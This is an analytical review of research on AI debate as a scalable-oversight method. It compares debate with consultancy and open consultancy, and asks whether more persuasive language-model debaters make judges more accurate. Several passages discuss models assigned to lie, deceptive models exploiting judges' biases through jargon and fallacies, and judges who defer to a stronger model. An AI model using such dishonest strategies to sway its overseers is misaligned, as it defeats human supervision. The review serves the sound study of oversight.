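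GPT-4 and the students also differed in more than skill. Much of the apparent trend in consultancy comes from GPT-4's trouble with lying, which may reflect its training to be honest rather than a general lack of ability.

This weakness made the forecast riskier, because the next experiment could easily have gone the other way if the differences were noise. A success would therefore be more impressive than correctly predicting that a well-established trend would continue. The forecast specified the direction of the effect for each protocol, but not its size.

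The prediction that debate would improve as debaters became more skilled was riskier than the prediction that consultancy would get worse as consultants became more convincing. A sceptic about debate would also expect consultancy to get worse. Someone who thinks eloquence sways judges more than truth does would expect skilled debaters to make debate worse too, although someone who thinks debate helps by retrieving evidence might expect them to find better quotes.

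The forecast was made with some knowledge of other data. Bowman's slides mention experiments at Anthropic in 2023 in which a model judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% as debaters became more effective, though the researchers were also training the judge. Bowman also coauthored the study by Khan and colleagues, which found both trends three months later. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) confirmed only the trend for debate.

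The forecast might eventually fail if, as Michael and colleagues feared, their debaters missed strong dishonest strategies or gave up on them too soon. In that case, the 84% partly reflects poor lying. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because a reader would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the honest debater could answer it and whether the judge would believe it. Judges do have weaknesses to exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that tactics such as jargon and fallacies moved human verdicts an average of 8.6 points toward the side using them.

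Michael and colleagues proposed training AI debaters against each other to look for dishonest strategies that win debates. They warned against using only models already trained to be honest, because such strategies might then first appear in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had learned to answer them.

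## Do more persuasive debaters lead judges to truer answers?

In November 2023, Michael and colleagues predicted that judges would become more accurate as debaters grew more skilled, and less accurate as consultants did. Khan and colleagues reported both trends in experiments with language models in February 2024. The rise in accuracy with debaters' skill is the strongest candidate for a successful novel prediction among the early results, because anyone who thinks eloquence beats truth would have expected accuracy to fall.

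The result would also be useful to developers. When they don't know the right answers, they can still reward debaters for winning, but this is only safe if debaters who win more often also lead judges to more accurate verdicts.

### Making debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters a story from *QuALITY*, hid it from the judge and provided the tool that verifies quotes. To get debaters of many strengths, they combined four language models with two ways of improving an argument before the judge reads it.

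In best-of-N selection, the debater writes *N* versions of its next argument, and a second model, which isn't given the story, picks the most convincing one. It reads each version next to a fixed reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong," and scores the version by estimating the probability that the debater's answer is correct. In one of the paper's examples, a debater had to argue that a story's narrator does not see a man named Gorb as a hero. One version scored 99.98% and another 95%, so the first was used in the debate.

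In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of an argument, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the argument. This method produced less persuasive debaters than best-of-N did. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognizing a good argument.

Neither method changes the debating model or requires an answer key. The selecting model picks convincing arguments for both sides, whichever answer is correct. Khan and colleagues also tuned the debaters' instructions to win more debates rather than to make judges more accurate. Judges would be very accurate if debaters gave up whenever they had to defend a wrong answer, but that would make the test worthless.

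### A tournament of 20 debaters

The 20 debaters were seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. The versions differed in how many arguments or criticisms they chose from, up to 32 arguments.

Khan and colleagues ran 40 matches rather than the 190 needed to pair every debater with every other. They used a format from chess in which each round pairs players with similar records. Each debater met four different opponents on a set of 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. In each match, the two debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers in between, so neither could gain from having the easier side.

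The researchers then converted the results to Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If debater A has the rating *E*<sub>A</sub> and debater B has *E*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of debates that A wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>B</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A should win 1 ÷ 1.56 = 64% of the time. If A is 200 points ahead, the power is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, and A should win 76% of the time. Only the difference matters, so the researchers could set the rating of plain Claude 2.1 to zero. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 arguments had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 had a rating of −60. With a difference of 201 points, the first should beat the second about 76% of the time.

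This overall rating measures persuasiveness, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to split each debater into two players, one always defending the correct answer and the other always defending the wrong one. The difference between their ratings shows how much more persuasive the debater is when arguing for the correct answer.

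Finally, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 questions that had not been used for the ratings. The judge's accuracy for that debater is the share of these debates in which the judge chose the correct answer.

### What happened to accuracy

Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judges were also more accurate when higher-rated debaters argued against copies of themselves. Both patterns appeared with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates. By contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

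The paper's main accuracy figures are for GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants that chose from 16 arguments:

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With the full story, the model judge scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues had chosen them from 30 candidates by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, so that the selection didn't depend on the answer key. The 60% accuracy for people without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

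The tournament used only model judges, and there is much less evidence for the same trend in people. In a separate experiment with 32 questions, human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, as the forecast implies. But their accuracy was very similar with two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60, even though the rating gap between these two was more than twice the gap between the Claude version and the best GPT-4-Turbo debater. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. A rating from model judges is therefore only a rough guide to how a debater will affect people.

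### One finding or two?

When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge is right exactly when the copy with the correct answer wins, so the judge's accuracy equals the correct side's win rate. Khan and colleagues present the correct side's growing advantage and judges' rising accuracy as separate insights, but in these debates the Elo formula gives the accuracy directly from the advantage. A debater rated 100 points higher when arguing for the correct answer should lead to 64% accuracy, and one rated 200 points higher to 76%.

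However, neither result follows automatically from an increase in persuasiveness. In the following example, with invented ratings, a weak debater improves by an average of 100 points in three different ways:

| Debater | Rating with correct answer | Rating with wrong answer | Advantage | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improving | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Both sides improve equally | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |
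| The correct side improves more | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| The wrong side improves more | 120 | 80 | 40 | 56% |

Khan and colleagues found the result in the third row, whereas a sceptic who worries about eloquence would expect the one in the last row. This is one important discovery. Measuring accuracy on 400 new questions also checks that the advantage was not limited to the 291 questions used for the ratings, and that it persists when the opponents are equally strong. This check is better counted as a successful repetition than as a second confirmed prediction.

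Part of the fall in accuracy with consultants, however, follows from arithmetic. Suppose that consultants, who defend the wrong answer half of the time, persuade the judge in 80% of all sessions. Accuracy is highest if honest consultants always succeed and dishonest ones succeed 60% of the time. The judge is then right in every honest session and 40% of the dishonest ones, or 70% overall. If consultants succeed 90% of the time, accuracy can't exceed 60%, and if they always succeed, it must be 50%. Khan and colleagues added this last case to their data as a point when they fitted a trend line.

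Debate has no such ceiling. Two copies of the same debater share the wins however persuasive they are, while the judge's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. This is another reason to treat the debate half of the forecast as the riskier one.

### Was it a novel prediction?

The forecast predates the tournament data, since Michael and colleagues' paper is dated November 15, 2023, and Khan and colleagues ran the tournament between December 18 and 29. But the two teams were connected through Samuel Bowman, who is an author of both papers, and Khan and colleagues thank Michael and Rein, two of Bowman's coauthors on the earlier paper, for technical insights and discussions. Khan and colleagues had also started testing debates on human judges on November 9, six days before the date of the forecast.

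These connections don't invalidate the prediction, which was made before the tournament and so could not have been fitted to its results. But they do mean that the test was not run by outsiders who might have welcomed the prediction's failure.

The evidence available at the time left it uncertain whether the forecast would succeed. The data behind it were limited, and *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* reports that Ansh Radhakrishnan, who later coauthored Khan and colleagues' paper, had found in November 2023 that accuracy on *QuALITY* did not improve as training made debaters more persuasive.

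The forecast gave only a direction, so even a very small rise in accuracy would have confirmed it. Khan and colleagues also made two choices that improved the chances of success. They settled on hidden stories after debate had failed to help in their earlier experiments without hidden text, and they used GPT-4-Turbo both to select arguments and to judge debates. When they selected arguments with GPT-4-Base, an earlier model without the usual training to be helpful and honest, judges were less accurate and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker. They write that they matched the selecting and judging models to get the highest accuracy from debate, so this choice, unlike the tuning of the instructions, depended on the answer key.

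Matching the models is defensible, because in the 2018 game the debaters also try to win over the actual judge. But developers who train debaters usually can't ask people for millions of verdicts, so they would have to use a model that imitates human judges. The result with GPT-4-Base suggests that some of the benefit could disappear if the model imitates them poorly.

The prediction that more persuasive debaters would lead judges to truer answers was novel relative to the sceptical view that eloquence misleads judges, although the choice of setting qualifies this somewhat. Other rival explanations are harder to rule out.

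### Did the models simply lie badly?

Developers had trained these models to be honest, and some debaters conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues gave the debater with the wrong answer advice on how to deceive, but judges became more accurate, usually because that debater then admitted its answer was wrong. The researchers dropped the advice, gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the answer, and chose wrong answers plausible enough to defend.

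*Arguing for the truth*, a small study of 50 debates between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, found that both models did better when defending correct answers. In mathematics and physics, some debaters abandoned the answer they had to defend. Claude wrote in a note to the human evaluator, "as a mathematician, I must acknowledge when a mathematical argument is definitively incorrect."

Honesty training may well explain why the correct side had an advantage, but it does less to explain why that advantage grew. If a model argues halfheartedly for wrong answers, choosing the best of 16 attempts should remove the weak ones and help the wrong side most. Khan and colleagues found that argument quality varied more on the wrong side, which left more weak arguments to discard. They used the same reasoning to explain why selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Yet in debate,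 with the same models and selection method, the correct side gained more.

The obvious difference between the two protocols is that debate has an opponent, who also improves and can bring up what a dishonest debater leaves out. This comparison is some of the best evidence in the paper for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is limited, because best-of-N can only choose from arguments that an honesty-trained model generates, so it can't find a strategy for lying that the model would never generate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not work with deceptive models.

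A related explanation is that models argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) recorded each model's position before the debates and found that models were more persuasive when defending that position. A debater that has read a *QuALITY* story will usually believe the correct answer, and a more capable model will believe it more often. The correct side's advantage would then grow with the debater's ability, even if truth itself made no difference. But a debater with a mistaken belief might be better at arguing for the wrong answer.

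This could explain much of the difference between the four models, and Khan and colleagues found that the choice of model affected persuasiveness most. It can't easily explain the gains within one model, because GPT-4-Turbo has the same beliefs about a story whether it writes one argument or 16.

### Did the better debaters just quote better?

The retrieval explanation is a stronger alternative. More persuasive debaters used longer quotes and more verified quotes, while weaker debaters more often invented quotes or repeated themselves. Selecting among several arguments, or revising them after criticism, increased the number of verified quotes for every model. The judge was told to trust only verified quotes, so an argument with good quotes was both more persuasive and more informative.

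More accurate quoting by stronger debaters could alone produce the observed trend. A judge learns little from two weak debaters who cite lines that aren't in the story, and has to guess. If two strong debaters quote accurately, the judge can work out the answer from the evidence, which usually favors the true answer. Khan and colleagues' human judges also depended on quotes. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had used the evidence poorly.

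If this explanation is right, accuracy should stop rising once both debaters quote well. The central claim implies it should keep rising as the debaters also get better at exposing each other's errors. The tournament can't distinguish between the two because quotes and arguments improved together. A better test would give both debaters the same fixed set of quotes and select only for how well they argue from those quotes. If accuracy still rose with persuasiveness, retrieval couldn't explain the increase.

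Khan and colleagues state that their results depend on the quote tool. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence the judge can trust, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

### A dispute about the abstract

When the team presented the work online, a reader who liked it complained that the abstract overstated the result by saying that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions. The reader wanted the claim limited to one dataset and to judges who lacked information but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. The reader wrote that people should take the paper as having found a case where debate works, not as having picked an interesting task and then learned that debate works on it. The appendix described failures on other tasks, which the main text hardly mentioned.

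One author agreed and promised to qualify the abstract. The current version of Khan and colleagues' preprint, dated July 2024, opens the sentence with "On the *QuALITY* comprehension task," but the version in the conference proceedings keeps the original wording. Another reader objected that "leads" in the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, suggests a general law, whereas "led" would describe an experiment, but the title didn't change.

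The author's reply also reported results that weaken the main finding. Debate helped a great deal when GPT-4-Turbo judged, only slightly when Claude 2.1 did, and not clearly when GPT-3.5 did. The author noted that the team had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on *QuALITY*, and hoped someone would test it on other datasets.

The author also wrote that it would not be surprising, or a big reason to doubt debate, if people who knew they were arguing before a model judge found odd strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The author's reason was that current models are so easy to exploit. That may be right, but it means the author had an explanation ready for one kind of failure before anyone observed it. More helpfully, the author said they would become less confident in debate if a next-generation model debated in front of a GPT-4 judge that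 could see everything, on tasks where the newer model was much better, and the judge did no better than alone.

### A cheap replication

Fleming repeated part of the experiment for a course project, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, using GPT-4 Turbo for every role on 40 *QuALITY* questions. The run took about four hours and cost around $60. Fleming predicted in advance that debate would raise the judge's accuracy by at least 20 points.

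| Condition | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant with the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Consultant with the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Judge reads the story | 34 | 85% |

The gain from debate was 42.5 points, well above the prediction. Debate did better than consultancy whether the average for consultancy was 57.5%, as Fleming reports, or 65%, as calculated from the table's counts (52 correct verdicts in 80 sessions).

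Fleming was not part of the team, but used its code, dataset and judge model, and asked one of its members technical questions. The replication is good evidence that the basic result wasn't a fluke or a reporting mistake, but it provides no evidence about other kinds of question.

Fleming's experiment also didn't test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The debaters wrote one argument each, with no selection, so they all had the same strength. Judge accuracy was 82.5%, higher than the 76% that Khan and colleagues reported for debaters choosing from 16 arguments. With only 40 questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so this doesn't show that selection is useless. But debaters clearly didn't need it to help a judge who couldn't see the story.

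### A weaker effect on other tasks

A better test of the forecast came in July 2024, when Kenton and colleagues measured persuasiveness on a wide range of tasks. In some, as in *QuALITY*, only the debaters could see the text. In others, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four arguments. Each pair of debaters wrote only opening arguments, without seeing each other's, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 such pairings. Their Elo formula divides the difference in ratings by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead means a 61% win rate rather than 64%. The ratings in the two papers therefore aren't on the same scale.

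All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. This agrees with Khan and colleagues and extends their finding to tasks without hidden text, where the advantage was often clearer. The surprising part of the earlier result was that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, and that pattern was much less consistent here. The advantage seemed to increase slightly with persuasiveness on hidden-text tasks, but there was no clear trend on the other tasks.

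More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the judge couldn't see the text. When the judge could see everything, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get themselves. They called the overall result weakly promising and warned that the stronger trend on *QuALITY* might not carry over to other tasks.

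The retrieval explanation would lead us to expect this difference between tasks. It also fits the improved accuracy on the hidden-text tasks. Debaters could anticipate objections but couldn't respond to their opponents, so refutation didn't cause the improvement. Supporters of debate can fairly reply that skilled debaters have little chance to expose lies without rebuttals, and that the test might have missed an effect that longer debates would show.

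Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's persuasiveness rating but did not significantly raise judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly negative sign, since researchers use selection as a stand-in for training. However, they had the debating model compare its own arguments, unlike Khan and colleagues, and chose from four arguments rather than 16. With so few debaters, the remaining trend between persuasiveness and accuracy depends almost entirely on differences between models. More capable models differ in knowledge and reading skill as well as in persuasiveness, so the trend can't show which of these helped the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also notes that the earlier studies all tested only a few models.

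*Inference only debate experiments using math problems* repeated the test with more debaters on one kind of task. Seven models debated 100 grade-school math problems in front of four judges, all of whom could see the whole problem. Again, more persuasive debaters didn't lead to more accurate verdicts. The judges also disagreed about which debaters were persuasive. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 judge with a larger Llama 2 model. A debater can therefore get a high rating because it belongs to the same model family as the judge, regardless of whether its answer is true.

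## Was beating a single adviser a demanding test?

The most consistent result in debate's favor is its advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues found this advantage with human debaters, Khan and colleagues with models, and Kenton and colleagues across nine tasks, including some with no hidden text. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, accuracy was about the same before and after consultancy (51.25% and 48.75%). The main exceptions to debate's advantage are GPT-4's debates in 2023 and two small pilots about code. The researchers attributed these results to models that argued too weakly for wrong answers.

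A consistent result is strong evidence only if the comparison was hard to win. Kenton and colleagues themselves suspected that consultancy was easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

### What trust earns under each protocol

A judge's accuracy with a single adviser is

*p* × (share of correct advice accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong advice rejected),

where *p* is the share of questions on which the adviser defends the correct answer. In consultancy the experimenter sets *p* at 50%. In open consultancy the adviser defends the answer it believes, so *p* is the adviser's own accuracy. The table compares three judges and assumes an adviser who is right 88% of the time.

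| Judge | Consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the adviser | 50% | 88% |
| Accepts 90% of correct advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice | 75% | 86.4% |
| Ignores the adviser and guesses | 50% | 50% |

In open consultancy, a judge who trusts the adviser completely does better than the careful judge in the second row, but in consultancy the same judge does no better than guessing. Judges who tend to believe what they read will therefore do badly in consultancy. This tendency does less harm in a debate, because a judge can't believe both sides.

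Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that saying debate beats consultancy amounts to saying that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time.

### Why use an adviser who often lies?

Michael and colleagues chose the even split because they meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF. A model trained with RLHF may lie only rarely, whereas consultancy produces lies on demand, so researchers can measure how well judges cope with them. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a real model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time.

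The even split also gives both protocols the same starting point. One of the researchers behind the New York University experiments explained why in an online discussion of *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it "while not supervising it at all." A judge can't do this in a debate with assigned sides. The researcher added that nobody would want to use consultancy with an even split to answer real questions.

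There is a further argument for the even split. Suppose an adviser's reward is simply the judge's vote. If honest advisers win a share *a* of their sessions and dishonest ones a share *b*, the judge's accuracy is ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*), so

*a* − *b* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The same formula holds for a debate between equals, where one side's win is the other's loss. Michael and colleagues' 74% for consultancy therefore means that honest consultants won 48 percentage points more often than dishonest ones, and their 84% for debate means that honest debaters won 68 points more often. On this measure, debate gave a stronger incentive to tell the truth.

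Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure that incentive directly, as

log(judge's probability for the true answer when the agent defends it) − log(judge's probability for the false answer when the agent defends that).

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, their logarithmic scores differ by about 0.29. The paper calls the earlier comparisons incorrect because accuracy in consultancy isn't equivalent to this measure. That is true for the logarithmic score, but accuracy and the measure agree when the reward is a simple vote, so the objection is weaker than it sounds.

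An experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gives a better reason to doubt the baseline. They used 100 grade-school math questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a squared-error version of the score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4 and consultancy about 0.3. But when the judge read a single one-sided argument and asked no questions, the score was 1.23. They concluded that talking with the adviser had made the judge easier to manipulate. With one judge model and so few questions, this is only suggestive. Still, debate beat consultancy by more than a point and the single argument by less than 0.2, so most of its lead over consultancy came from how badly consultancy did.

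### Letting the adviser choose

Roger argued that researchers should compare debate with a stronger rival, open consultancy. Roger had in mind a model that might mislead its overseers on purpose. In open consultancy, as Roger defined it, the model picks an answer and writes a justification. A less knowledgeable judge then estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the model receives that probability as its training reward. After training, the developer accepts the model's answers without consulting the judge.

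When a model can choose its side, training pushes it toward whichever side is easier to argue. If the truth is easier to argue, even an untrustworthy model will learn to defend it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that on every question a judge believes honest arguments 70% of the time and dishonest ones 60% of the time. Accuracy in consultancy is 55%. In open consultancy, a fully trained adviser that knows the answers would always defend the correct one, because that earns a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.6, and accuracy would be 100%. If the two percentages were swapped, accuracy would be 45% in consultancy and 0% in open consultancy.

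Roger described cases in which open consultancy should even beat debate. In one, the experts don't know that the judge understands only Spanish, and few of the quotes are in Spanish. In most debates, the judge understands neither side and has to guess. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which side to defend and does best by always defending the truth, in case the judge understands the evidence.

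The New York University researcher replied that debate can have the same advantage, because a model trained on debate verdicts would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with a debate in which the model chooses its side. Roger accepted the point about training.

Khan, first author of the study of persuasive debaters, objected that the same argument can be more or less convincing depending on the protocol. For example, Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to choose between them. Truth might then have a large advantage in debate but none in consultancy. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very smart AI systems, but thought only experiments could show when the difference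 starts to matter, and on which tasks.

Roger also published forecasts, giving a 70% chance that open consultancy, with training, would beat both consultancy and debate on QuALITY. The chance was 50% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. These forecasts are more specific than anything the debate programme had published about consultancy.

### What happened when models chose their side

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would choose and the other defends the alternative. Roger considered it essential to train the adviser to be convincing. Kenton and colleagues didn't do this, so their results don't settle whether Roger's forecasts are correct.

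The researchers reused arguments they had already generated. They selected the consultancies in which the adviser happened to be defending the answer that the same model, Gemini Pro 1.5, gave when it worked alone. In the debates, they marked the debater who was defending that answer. The model's answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of questions with images.

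Judges agreed with the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate on every type of task, perhaps because nobody challenged the adviser. On hidden-text tasks, this made them more accurate overall in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, and weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

The results looked different when Kenton and colleagues separated the questions the model had got right from those it had got wrong. Judges did slightly worse in debate than in open consultancy when the model was right. When it was wrong, they usually accepted its answer in open consultancy but noticed the error far more often in debate. They also followed a wrong adviser more often in open consultancy than in ordinary consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because questions that mislead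 a strong model are harder than average, whereas an adviser told to lie may have to lie about an easy question.

These comparisons rest on fairly few errors. With 128 questions per task, the model would have been wrong on roughly 46 hidden-text questions, 102 other text questions and 37 questions with images. The first published version also contained a mistake, which Kenton and colleagues found after Roger noticed that weak judges were doing worse than if they had trusted the adviser. The code had selected advisers by the judge's own answers instead of the stronger model's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy scored about as well as the stronger model did alone, as they would if they mostly deferred to it.

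### Why errors matter more in training

Average accuracy can hide what matters most when verdicts serve as rewards. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 88 right. The other figures are invented but follow the pattern Kenton and colleagues found.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.2% | 80.8% |
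| Average reward for a correct answer | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Open consultancy is more accurate here, but correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so training would give the model no reason to correct its 12 errors and might reinforce them. In the debate, a correct answer earns 0.35 more than a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues, who use open consultancy as their main baseline, add that rewarding a wrong answer is worse for training than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable instead of only withholding a reward. On code and logic problems with no hidden information, their judges gave better verdicts in debate with three of five pairs of models, mainly because they endorsed fewer wrong answers.

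However, a good judge must catch errors without rejecting many correct answers. A judge who flips a coin rejects half of all wrong answers, but also half of the correct ones. Kenton and colleagues' result is encouraging because the gain on wrong answers was much larger than the loss on correct ones.

### Can a judge do better than trust?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #72*, thought that Kenton and colleagues' experiment avoided the real problem. In his view, everyone knew that Gemini Pro 1.5 wasn't trying to deceive anybody, so a much weaker judge would probably lose accuracy if it did anything except trust the model. But such trust, he wrote, "breaks down catastrophically when you need the judge the most," which is when the stronger model is deceptive.

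One of the researchers replied that even when the model is honest, a judge should in theory be able to do better than by trusting it, because honest models make mistakes that debate is supposed to expose. The researcher also thought Mowshowitz's conclusion was too strong, since the results were mixed and came from models not trained to debate.

A judge does better than always accepting the model's answer only by rejecting more wrong answers than correct ones. If the model is right on 88 of 100 questions and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of those correct answers, accuracy falls by 8.8 points. The judge would have to catch more than 73% of the 12 errors to more than make up for that loss. This is possible, but it gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake.

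Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the strategy of always believing the model OpenTrust. In a small test on math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well on average accuracy. But the model would earn as much by lying as by telling the truth, so their measure of the incentive for honesty would be zero.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested their registered prediction that people who consulted a language model would be more accurate than the model alone. Each of 192 participants answered four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the model was usually right, and by design it was right on exactly three of the four questions, so accepting its every answer would have scored 75%. The prediction failed. Participants were right 55% of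 the time before consulting the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's score.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the benefit was not significant in the planned analysis. In an unplanned analysis, reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with AI judges.

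An earlier, more optimistic result may have depended on people deferring to the model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* found that people with a model's help outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on general-knowledge questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Many may have answered the questions they already knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

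### How risky was the prediction?

The risk of predicting that debate would win depends on what it had to beat.

| Debate compared with | Risk | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Low | Debate usually wins |
| Open consultancy, by overall performance | High | Mixed: debate loses on hidden-text tasks, but wins with some pairs of models on code and logic |
| Open consultancy, by errors caught | Low to moderate | Debate usually wins |
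| Always trusting the stronger model | High | No clear win |

Debate's win over consultancy counts against the rival view that judges follow the more eloquent speaker regardless of the truth, because such judges would score about 50% under both protocols. But retrieval, or just hearing two sides, could explain the win equally well. Researchers need a baseline with two advisers who never answer each other to find out whether replies matter, and one where the judge answers without an adviser to find out whether the judge needs help at all.

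The finding about errors is more useful to developers, but it wasn't a surprising prediction either. Roger, who had argued hardest for open consultancy, saw it as a way to learn what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes, and so was "not surprised at all" that it did poorly when the adviser was mistaken. Roger thought it more important to find out whether an adviser trained to be convincing would learn to defend answers it believes are wrong but easier to argue for.

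A sceptic should accept a test that compares open debate with open consultancy, gives both the same training, and reports separately how often judges accept the model's correct answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. Debate would pass if it produced a wider gap than consultancy does between the model's rewards for correct and wrong answers. The most demanding version would also require a weak judge to be right more often after a debate than the stronger model is on its own. Kenton and colleagues' judges didn't achieve this on any of the text-only task types.

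## Does debate help when the judge lacks skill and not information?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for supervising systems that reason better than their overseers, but most of its early successes came from experiments that hid a text from the judge. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate has to beat the judge answering alone. In 2024 experiments of this kind, debate gave most judges little or no advantage. Some pairs of newer models did better in 2026, and the researchers who tested them proposed a condition to explain which pairs did.

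### Nine tasks and four judges

In July 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, compared the protocols on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each.

| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation of the answer |
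| GPQA | Very hard science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | High school and college exams in many subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school math, with solutions written as code | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, choosing each speech from four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All four are weak by the standards of 2026. The table compares debate with direct answering on the eight text-only tasks.

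| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images, and the difference on those was not significant (*p* = 0.11). On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text itself, so debate was a poor substitute for showing the judge the text.

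Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to gain much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters, so its results showed little about supervision. They considered the other two judges the most informative and concluded that debate helped slightly or not at all.

Excluding Gemini Pro 1.5 could have been justified in advance, because debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. Excluding Gemma 7B is harder to justify, because a judge far weaker than the debaters is the case that matters most in the long run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate harms judges below some threshold of ability, which fits Gemma 7B's result but doesn't explain why debate also harmed the strongest judge.

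The one positive result is weak evidence. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p* below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Counting only the two informative judges, it would still be about 10%.

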